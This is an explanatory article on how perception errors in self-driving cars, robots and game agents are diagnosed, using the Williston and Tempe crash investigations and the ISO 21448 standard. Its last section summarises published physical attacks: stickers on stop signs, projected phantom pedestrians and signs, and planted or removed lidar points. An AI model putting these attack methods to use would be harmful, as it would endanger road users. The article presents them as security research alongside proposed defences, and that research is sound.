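# Perception failures in game-playing agents, robots and self-driving cars

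## How an agent turns sensor data into action, and where errors enter

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Self-driving cars, household robots and programs that play video games from the screen must all work out what is around them from camera images or other sensor data, a process called perception. A perception failure occurs when this process goes wrong and the agent acts badly as a result. For example, a car may brake for an obstacle that does not exist, or a robot may reach past a cup in plain view of its camera.

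Bad behaviour can also come from bad decisions. A perception error is a task-relevant difference between the agent's estimate of the scene and the true scene. The policy is the part of the agent, or the function it has learned, that maps what it perceives to actions. A policy error is a bad action that the agent would still choose if its estimate of the scene were correct. The distinction affects what engineers should repair. If a car detects a pedestrian but doesn't stop, a better detector won't fix the problem.

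### The chain in a modular system

In a modular system, separate parts handle successive stages of the decision, and engineers can read what each part passes to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual order as sensing, localisation, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 28 metres ahead, three metres from the car's path. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the raw data, and localisation places the car on a map. Detection marks a cluster of pixels or laser returns as an object, and classification labels it a pedestrian. Tracking links the object to detections in earlier frames to estimate its speed, say 1.5 metres per second towards the car's lane. Prediction then calculates that the car and the pedestrian will reach the same spot in two seconds.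 The planner chooses a trajectory that slows the car, and the controller converts it into brake pressure.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) expresses this chain as R = DP(W + E), where W is the true set of objects, E is the perception error, DP is the driving policy and R is the car's response. A bad response can come from E, from DP, or from a policy that copes badly with the particular errors in its perception.

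### End-to-end systems

In an end-to-end system, one trained network maps sensor data to actions without a prescribed intermediate description of the scene. The pixels showing a pedestrian change the activity inside the network, which changes the steering and braking. Some of that activity may correspond to "pedestrian, moving left", but the design doesn't require this. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that engineers can pinpoint a faulty module in a modular system, while errors in an end-to-end system are hard to trace because it lacks intermediate outputs. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company's older modular approach was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla still dropped that approach because writing human values into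 code proved very difficult.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two other reasons to give up readable modules. Engineers may tune a detector to a score that has little to do with good planning, and the summary the detector passes on can discard information the planner needed. The paper also describes the label "end-to-end" as overloaded. Many systems with that label still produce object lists, maps or predicted paths inside the network, but they are end-to-end because training optimises all of these for the final driving behaviour.

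The robotaxi company Waymo runs a hybrid of this kind. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published by Waymo, describes a model in which training signals flow through the whole system and the parts exchange learned numerical codes, but which also outputs readable objects and road elements for checking. Engineers can therefore compare the object list with the scene, but a correct list is weaker evidence than it would be in a modular system, because the chosen trajectory may also depend on the learned codes. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo objects to networks that turn raw pixels directly into steering commands, because their decisions are hard to inspect. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of such networks, and notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends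 also favour the company's own head start.

Agents built on language models fall somewhere between the two designs. In the pipeline for simulated robots in *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model first describes the current image in words, then reflects on past actions, reasons about the goal, writes a plan and converts the plan into executable commands. The description resembles the object list of a modular system, but the same model has access to the image throughout, so it can act on something the description omits or ignore something it mentions.

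### Kinds of perception error

A spurious detection, or false positive, is an object that the agent registers but that is not in the scene. Engineers often call it a ghost. A missed detection, or false negative, is an object in the sensor data that the agent does not register. In a misclassification, the agent gives a real object the wrong label, such as labeling a cyclist as a pedestrian. Piazzoni and colleagues add a category for errors in an object's measured properties, such as its position or size. The categories can overlap. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a large enough position error can count as a miss in one place and a ghost in another.

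Lost tracking is harder to notice, because the detection in every frame may be correct. The system detects the pedestrian each time but fails to link the new detection to the old one, so it treats the pedestrian as a new object with no history from which to estimate its speed. Piazzoni and colleagues tested this in a simulator with Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a scenario modelled on the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. Detection was perfect in every frame, but as the chance of losing the track approached one half, the planner could no longer predict the pedestrian's path across the road, and the car did not brake.

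In another test, the car followed a vehicle in its own lane while detections dropped out at random. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more than their number. More frequent detection helped only until the system registered the vehicle about 75% of the time, and even a car that often missed the vehicle could avoid a collision if each gap was short. The usual scores for object detectors average over frames, so they don't capture either effect.

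How dangerous a perception error is depends on its position as well as its timing. *The missing link* (2021) notes that a missed object or a false detection may be hazardous close to the car but is benign far away. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) likewise separates missed obstacles on the car's path from those off it.

### Occlusion

Occlusion occurs when one object hides another, leaving little or no trace of the hidden object in the sensor data. A detector that fails to report a cyclist completely hidden behind a parked lorry has made no recognition mistake, because the cyclist does not appear in the data. If the agent saw the cyclist before the lorry hid them, the fault may lie in its memory. Memory is a practical weakness of language-model agents. Yang and colleagues found that the models they tested struggled to understand several past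 images at once, and so relied mainly on the current one.

When an agent has not seen an object, avoiding a collision depends on how cautiously it drives. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) isolates the effect of caution by assuming perfect perception of everything in the line of sight. In its simulation, a car approaches the crest of a hill with a stationary vehicle hidden beyond it. The car aims for 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, ignoring reaction delay. Near the crest it can see only 15 metres ahead. A planner that considers only visible objects holds its speed and cannot stop in time. To stop within 15 metres, the car would have to be travelling at about 12 metres per second or less.

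Nyberg and colleagues compared two remedies. A safety filter that checks the plan against possible hidden vehicles prevents a crash, but it triggers emergency braking at the crest even when the road beyond is empty. Their own planner accounts for the hidden space from the start and slows down early. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) reports a similar simulation with a pedestrian between parked cars. The planner that tracked hidden space had cut its speed by 65% by the time the pedestrian came into view, 6.5 metres away. The planner that did not track it swerved and cleared the pedestrian by 0.3 metres.

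Some planners assume that a "phantom" road user could emerge at top speed from any hidden area at any moment. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes the resulting driving as often overly conservative.

### Oracle substitution

The practical test for telling the two kinds of error apart is oracle substitution, which means replacing one part of the agent with a perfect version, rerunning the same episodes, and counting how many failures disappear. For perception, the perfect version is usually the true scene description, which a simulator can supply.

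Piazzoni and colleagues bypassed Apollo's own perception and fed its planner an object list directly, either accurate or with deliberate errors. In one test, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road. The car failed both when the list was accurate and when it misplaced the pedestrian, so the fault was in the driving policy and better sensors would not have helped.

An invented example shows how the count works. An agent succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes with its own perception and in 85 with the true scene. The substitution rescues 25 episodes, so we charge 25 failures to perception and the remaining 15 to the policy. (The second charge assumes that some policy could have succeeded in those 15; an impossible task is nobody's error.)

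Suppose the engineers improve the policy first. The new policy slows down whenever detections flicker. It succeeds in 90 of 100 episodes with the old perception system and in all 100 when given the true scene.

| | Original policy | Improved policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own perception | 60 | 90 |
| True scene | 85 | 100 |

When engineers fix the policy first, it accounts for 30 failures and perception for only 10, although the agent and the episodes are the same. The simplest breakdown that fits the table is 10 failures that only better perception would fix, 15 that only a better policy would fix, and 15 that either would fix. The last group counts toward whichever part the engineers fix first. Other systems have failures that disappear only when both parts improve, and those count toward whichever part the engineers fix second. A statement such as "perception causes 25 of the 40 failures"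 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the policy that the experimenters held fixed.

In real systems, errors at different stages can interact. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a program that captions images in three stages: a detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model writes candidate captions, and a ranker picks one. Crowdworkers corrected each stage's output by hand to simulate a repair. The share of satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 68.0% when only the detector was corrected, to 59.3% with only the language model corrected, and to 73.6% with only the ranker corrected. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%, a gain slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains.

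Some repairs made the captions less accurate. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the workers removed the incorrect word "computer" from the detector's list. The language model then rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person.

Improving a component by its own measure can also make the whole system worse. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) replaced a model that estimated distance from a pair of camera images with a more accurate one, then retrained the car detector that used its output. The detector's average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75, probably because the new model was better at close range but worse far away, where most of the cars were. The score was much higher, 68.06, when the detector used the true distances.

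To divide the blame between components, Wu and colleagues also define the upstream error as the loss that would remain if the downstream part were the best possible one for the inputs it actually receives. In the invented example, if the improved policy is the best available, this definition attributes 10 failures to perception, whereas the plain substitution attributed 25. Both figures are correct, because the 25 estimates how many failures better perception would prevent with today's policy, while the 10 estimates how many no policy could prevent with today's perception.

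Failures in long tasks are harder to trace because an early mistake affects everything after it. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. They corrected one output at one moment, let the agent continue, and checked whether it then succeeded. If several corrections would each have led to success, they attributed the failure to the earliest of those errors. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly assigns each failure to the first point in the causal chain that prevents completion. Such rules give each failure a single cause, but they tend to favour perception as that cause because it comes first at every step.

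The experimenter must also decide what the oracle contains. In *PRISM* (2026) and *SCOPER* (2026), two evaluations of agents in simulated environments, the oracle covers only visible objects. An oracle that also listed hidden objects would let Nyberg's incautious car stop in time, and the experimenter would then blame perception for missing something no detector could have seen.

### When a false detection matters

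Perception systems usually attach a probability to what they report, and the policy must decide how much probability is enough to act on. Let p be the probability that an obstacle is ahead, C_false the cost of braking for nothing and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real obstacle. Assume that braking always prevents the collision and costs nothing when the obstacle is real. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when

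p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a collision carries a loss of 99 units and a needless stop a loss of 1, the threshold for braking is 1 / 100, or 0.01. Suppose a shadow on the road produces a detection with p = 0.1. The car brakes, and on an empty road the only harm is a jolt. With a lorry close behind, a needless stop might carry a loss of 20 units, which raises the threshold to 20 / 119, or about 0.17. Given the same false detection, a policy that takes the lorry into account drives on, while a policy that keeps the threshold at 0.01 brakes hard and risks being hit from behind. The expected loss is 18 units for braking and 9.9 for driving on.

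Oracle substitution would attribute that braking to perception, because a planner given the true scene would not have braked. A higher threshold would also have prevented it, so it is the same kind of failure as the 15 in the invented example that either repair would fix. If the detector had reported the shadow with p = 0.9, both policies would have braked. The higher threshold would also let the car drive on towards a real obstacle that the detector rates at only 0.1.

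Some false detections hardly affect behaviour. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a car that was already planning to go straight when a false vehicle was detected on each side of it. The car drove almost exactly as before, although the planner's internal costs changed considerably.

### Attribution and controlled perturbation

Oracle substitution cannot be used on a pure end-to-end network, which has no place to insert the truth. One alternative is an attribution method, which estimates how much each input or internal feature contributed to the network's output. A simple version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The results can be laid over the image as a saliency map, which marks the regions to which the output is sensitive. The output may be an action or, in many game-playing agents, the value function, an estimate of the agent's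 future reward from its current situation. A bright patch over a shadow suggests that the shadow affected the braking, but does not establish that the network mistook the shadow for an obstacle. A saliency map also cannot mark an object that is wholly out of sight, like the hidden buzzsaw that caught an agent in the video game CoinRun.

In a controlled perturbation, an experimenter changes one element of the scene or image, holds everything else fixed and checks whether behaviour changes. For example, they might erase the shadow from a recorded frame and run the network again. If the braking stops, the edit caused the change, which is firmer evidence of cause than a sensitivity map. But a badly erased shadow can leave a smear unlike anything in the training images, and the network may be responding to the smear. Even a clean edit doesn't show why the shadow mattered. The network may have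 detected an obstacle, or it may have learned to brake at dark patches without representing any object.

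## Driving, 2016 to 2019: the Tempe crash and the detected pedestrian

Nobody can rerun a real crash with a perfect detector, so investigators have to work from the data the car recorded. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes. In the 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, the car never detected the obstacle, but in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the car detected the victim more than five seconds before hitting her.

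### Williston

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (33 metres per second) on a straight, dry highway in daylight. Tesla's driver-assistance package, Autopilot, was controlling its speed and steering. An oncoming lorry turned left across the road, and the car drove under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. Investigators found no record that the car's software had identified the lorry as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound, and the automatic emergency brakes did not engage.

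This was a missed detection, but its cause is less clear. The images that investigators recovered from the car's camera came from an earlier, unrelated event, so they don't show whether the sensors failed to pick up the trailer or the software discarded it. The braking software also required both the camera and the radar to detect any object that the camera could not classify as a vehicle.

The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to" identify a lorry crossing the car's path. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. The agency found no defect in the Tesla. The driver was supposed to compensate for this limitation, but in 37 minutes of driving on Autopilot the car sensed his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. On 1 March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under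 a trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Again, neither the driver nor the system stopped the car, as CFJC Today reported in *NTSB: Autopilot was in use before Tesla hit semitrailer* (2019).

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, at a place with no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted the car from a Volvo XC90. It had lidar, radar and cameras, and its modular software recorded intermediate outputs. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

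The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). "Other" was the software's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
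| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer past her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
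| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator, plan for a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had slowed from about 44 mph to 39 mph before the collision, but for a planned right turn at the next junction. The gradual slowdown in response to the pedestrian may not have started before the operator took over.

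### How the software lost her path

The software predicted an object's path from a goal typical of its label and from its tracking history, the positions where the software had already detected it. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict from their measured velocity that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

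Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's history. For instance, 4.2 seconds before impact, Herzberg's label changed from "other" to "vehicle". The software treated her as a new object with no known velocity and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, she had kept the label long enough to have a short history, so the software assumed she had a vehicle's usual goal and predicted that she would travel up the left lane. Then the label changed again and the process restarted. She was still to the left of the car, so neither prediction put her in its path.

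Her earlier positions would have been enough to show that she was crossing. The road widths in the NTSB report imply that she moved roughly 3 metres sideways in the 1.7 seconds between first being detected and entering the left lane. At that pace she would cross the lane, about 4 metres wide, in a little under 2.5 seconds. A simple extrapolation would therefore have placed her in the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the car arrived, the same moment the lidar found her partly inside it. The simulation of this crash by Piazzoni and colleagues isolates the same loss of tracking.

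The assumption that unknown objects stay still also made the software's only planned evasive manoeuvre unworkable. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass the pedestrian on the right, the direction in which she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds, that route was no longer possible.

### The second of withheld braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

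Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that did not exist. Raising the threshold for braking is another way to deal with false alarms. With the delay, the car lost a full second even when the hazard was real and the detection was certain.

After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to lessen an impact. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake hard when the car could no longer avoid a crash.

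Removing the delay alone would not have made the car brake hard. Under the jerk limit, the brakes needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The collision was already unavoidable within Uber's limits, so the software would have started its alert and gradual slowdown a second earlier.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off in self-driving mode. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations, braking delayed the simulated car long enough for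 her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

Late recognition therefore does not fully explain an impact at 39 mph. However, Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking policy but not whether Volvo's detector would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, partly answered that question with a track test meant to replicate the conditions of the crash. A standard XC90 approached a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

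### Perception, prediction or policy

The chain of errors runs through every stage of the software.

| Link in the chain | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Labels of vehicle, other and bicycle, but never pedestrian | Perception |
| Loss of tracking history at each change of label | Perception or prediction |
| Assumption that "other" objects stay still | Prediction |
| No goal of crossing for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Prediction |
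| One-second suppression of braking | Policy |
| No hard braking merely to lessen an impact | Policy |

The lost history is difficult to classify as a failure of perception or of policy. Velocity is part of any useful description of a moving person, so an estimate of the scene without it contains a perception error. But the sensors had supplied the positions, and the software disregarded them because of a rule for predicting paths. Prediction can be counted as part of either perception or policy. In the formula from Piazzoni and colleagues, the driving policy covers everything that happens after the car has its list of objects, including prediction.

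The software's failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian has two possible explanations. In one passage, the NTSB attributes it to her being away from a crosswalk, because the design did not consider jaywalkers. In its analysis, however, the NTSB writes that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* (2019), published before the final report, took the first view and described a system that could label people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. If so, better sensors could not have produced the right label. But the software's rules for predicting paths covered people it had labelled as pedestrians away from crosswalks, so an ordinary misclassification is more likely.

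Applying oracle substitution on paper doesn't identify a single cause either. If the software had received a steady, correct label and an accurate velocity from the start, it might have predicted that Herzberg would cross, although the NTSB says only that such a prediction was possible. If the labels had kept changing but the software had retained her positions, a prediction based on her movement would have left ample room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres from the collision point, and under Uber's own braking limits it needed about 42 metres to stop, including the distance travelled while the brakes built up. If perception and prediction had both failed as they did, but the car had braked as firmly as Volvo's system from the moment the software recognised the emergency, she would probably have escaped or been hit at a much lower speed.

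Any one of these repairs would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The Tempe crash is therefore like the failures in the earlier invented example that are counted under whichever part the engineers fix first.

### The revised software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with a modified system. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian intended to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber gradually shortened the action suppression and then removed it. The car would brake in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, so the car could reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's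 emergency braking could stay on.

Uber simulated the crash with a later version of its software, from September 2018, using the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. The software labelled her a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

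The result is plausible, but it came from the company whose software had failed. The new software both labelled the pedestrian and predicted her path correctly, so the simulation cannot show whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough with the old, unstable labels. Testing that would require simulating the changes one at a time.

Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. These tests give little indication of how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

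### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last long glance lasted from 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

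This finding is compatible with a fault in the software, because the emergency policy depended on the operator. The software withheld braking partly so that she could act, but it first alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. People are also poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing causes. In autumn 2017 the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely checked video from the operator-facing camera. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its software had no way to represent a jaywalker's goal.

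### Hazards without a malfunction

Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the Tempe crash, and the driving software reported no sensor or system failure. Conventional safety engineering is poorly suited to such a case because it is designed to find broken parts or software that departs from its specification. The ISO 26262 series of car industry standards covers those faults, while ISO 21448 covers systems that behave dangerously without them. ISO 21448 addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

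These insufficiencies take two forms. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the designers' description of what the system should do. Either can be harmless until a triggering condition occurs. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the detector's poor accuracy is the performance insufficiency.

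In these terms, the unstable labels in Tempe were a performance insufficiency. The missing goal for jaywalkers, the loss of history and the rule against braking to lessen an impact were insufficiencies of specification. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The standard uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness in one element that becomes dangerous only when combined with weaknesses elsewhere. That term describes Tempe better than "perception failure" or "policy failure", because any one of several repairs could have interrupted the sequence of failures.

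In the same scheme, ISO classes inattention by a driver or operator as indirect misuse, because it does not cause the dangerous behaviour but makes it harder to control. If the inattention is foreseeable and the system can neither prevent it nor detect and mitigate it, that is a further insufficiency of the system. Uber's original camera recorded the operator without warning her, but the one installed after the crash sounds a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds. Using a system outside the conditions in its manual is direct misuse, even if the car permits it. The Williston driver did this by using Autopilot's steering on a highway with junctions, although Tesla's manual restricted it to roads with controlled entrances and exits.

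Uber could not have followed the standard before the crash, because the first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), appeared ten months later. A full international standard with the same title replaced it in June 2022 and extended its scope to all levels of driving automation. That standard applies to series-production vehicles, so a prototype like Uber's would fall outside its formal scope. The 2022 edition remains current, but ISO now lists it as "to be revised". The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Road vehicles*, and the second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026.

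## Experiments that plant false objects or hide real ones, 2017 to 2026

Security researchers can stage the same approach to a stop sign twice, once with a plain sign and once with stickers on it, whereas investigators cannot rerun a crash like the one in Tempe. The researchers usually want to know whether an attacker could endanger a vehicle, but the comparison is also a controlled perturbation, because the car should stop in both runs and only its perception differs. In the formula from Piazzoni and colleagues, R = DP(W + E), the experimenter chooses the perception error E, keeps the task-relevant objects W the same, and observes the response R.

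Testing a classifier on its own shows that the error can occur, but the car's response also depends on its other sensors, tracking and planner. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on car sensors, sets out the conditions an attack must meet at each step. For example, erasing an object from lidar data leads to a collision only if lidar dominates the combined sensor data and the object stays hidden continuously at close range.

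### Altered stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested image classifiers on their own. They built two networks that label road signs, then put black and white stickers, arranged to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign to make one of the networks label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. That network gave the wrong label for every photograph taken from fixed positions, and for 84.8% of the frames sampled from a phone video filmed in a car approaching at up to 20 mph. The stickers caused the errors, since the network labelled the unaltered sign correctly every time.

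The experiment used no driving software, and the researchers cropped each image around the sign by hand. With less careful cropping, the share of images given the intended wrong label fell to 70%. A car's detector has to find the sign in the whole frame before the sign can be labeled. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the attack failed against such detectors, although Eykholt and colleagues later fooled one with an improved version of their method. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions.

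### Commercial cars that remember signs

An attack that works on one car may fail on others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs with stickers, including the one from Eykholt and colleagues. Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so the researchers designed the stickers against public networks and checked whether they also worked on the cars.

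Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, three times each, at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park. The stickers had no effect in 28 combinations. They worked in all three runs of the other two, but both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when they tested transfer between models. Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, so they tested complete commercial recognition systems but not the cars' driving.

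They suggest that memory explains much of the difference. In a separate test, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. These systems store a sign's type and position until the car passes it, while ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

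Memory makes a sign harder to hide, because the stickers must work throughout the approach. It also makes a false sign easier to plant, because one brief detection is enough. Suppose a sign is in view for five seconds, the system needs one second to store it, and an attack has a 50% chance of success in each second. If the seconds are independent, the chance of hiding a real sign is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%,

while the chance of planting a false one is

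1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

Both attacks would score 50% if averaged over frames. Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to measurements at different distances. They estimated that the Eykholt method's success rate fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of whole approaches, even against the model for which they had designed the stickers. The calculation probably exaggerates the drop, because stickers that work at one distance are likely to work at the next.

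Memory also can't be the whole explanation. All six attacks failed on the one car without this long memory, and the car that the stickers fooled had it. Differences between the commercial networks and the public models must account for some of the failed attacks.

Memory has a similar effect to the braking threshold discussed earlier. A system that retains detections is less likely to lose a real sign when detection flickers, but it also keeps a mistaken one for longer. Uber's software in Tempe had the opposite weakness, because it discarded correct information whenever a label changed.

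### Projected phantoms

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial products, the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630 (a driver-assistance device that issues warnings). When they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a road, the Tesla braked from 18 mph to 14 mph. When they inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement for half a second, the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye gave false notifications in response to projected signs.

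These tests covered the whole chain from camera to brakes. The cause was a spurious detection, since a planner given an empty road would have had no reason to brake. A system that checked for depth could have rejected a flat image, but the Tesla, which had radar and ultrasonic sensors, still braked for an object with no depth. Requiring a second sensor to confirm every object can lead a car to miss real ones. The car in the Williston crash applied such a rule to objects its camera could not classify as vehicles, and it did not brake for the trailer.

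Nassi and colleagues proposed a check that uses only the camera. Four small networks assess a detected object's light, context, surface and depth, and a further step combines their outputs. In the researchers' tests, the check identified 99.4% of its targets with no false positives.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes phantoms in its tests on complete driving platforms, with a projector casting false lane lines onto the track. It distinguishes them from pixel-level attacks because phantoms "exploit the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". A lane detector that reports a convincing projected line as a lane marking is doing what its designers trained it to do, but it may never have had to learn the difference between an image of a lane marking and a marking that should guide the car.

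### False and missing objects in lidar data

A lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, so pulses from another laser can add false points to its data. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied Apollo, the open-source driving system that Piazzoni and colleagues also used. Adding points in the shape of a wall or another object never produced an obstacle in Apollo's output. When the researchers optimised the arrangement of the points, about 75% of their attempts on recorded sensor data created a false obstacle a few metres ahead of the car.

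They then ran Apollo's planner on the altered data in a simulator. The car went from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second. This deceleration, about 12 metres per second squared, is more than an ordinary car can usually achieve. It was possible because the simulator moved the car exactly as planned without modelling its physics. The experiment therefore covered perception and planning, but not a physical car. In another scene, a false obstacle kept the car waiting after a traffic light had turned green. By default, Apollo could steer around a stationary obstacle only from at least 15 metres away.

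It also exposed a weakness in Apollo's perception. With 20 planted points, the system reported an obstacle of 283 points, including real reflections from the road surface. Before detection, Apollo flattens the three-dimensional data onto a grid and keeps only a summary of the heights in each square, which made it easier for the software to merge points on the ground with the planted points above it. The researchers proposed removing ground reflections first or keeping more information about height.

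Other researchers have hidden real objects. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) targeted standalone detectors by making an object's points appear farther away. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) removed the points of real obstacles before the data reached the perception software. The result resembles occlusion more than an ordinary missed detection, because even a better lidar detector would not find the obstacle. But there is no parked lorry or hill crest from which the planner could infer that part of the road is out of view.

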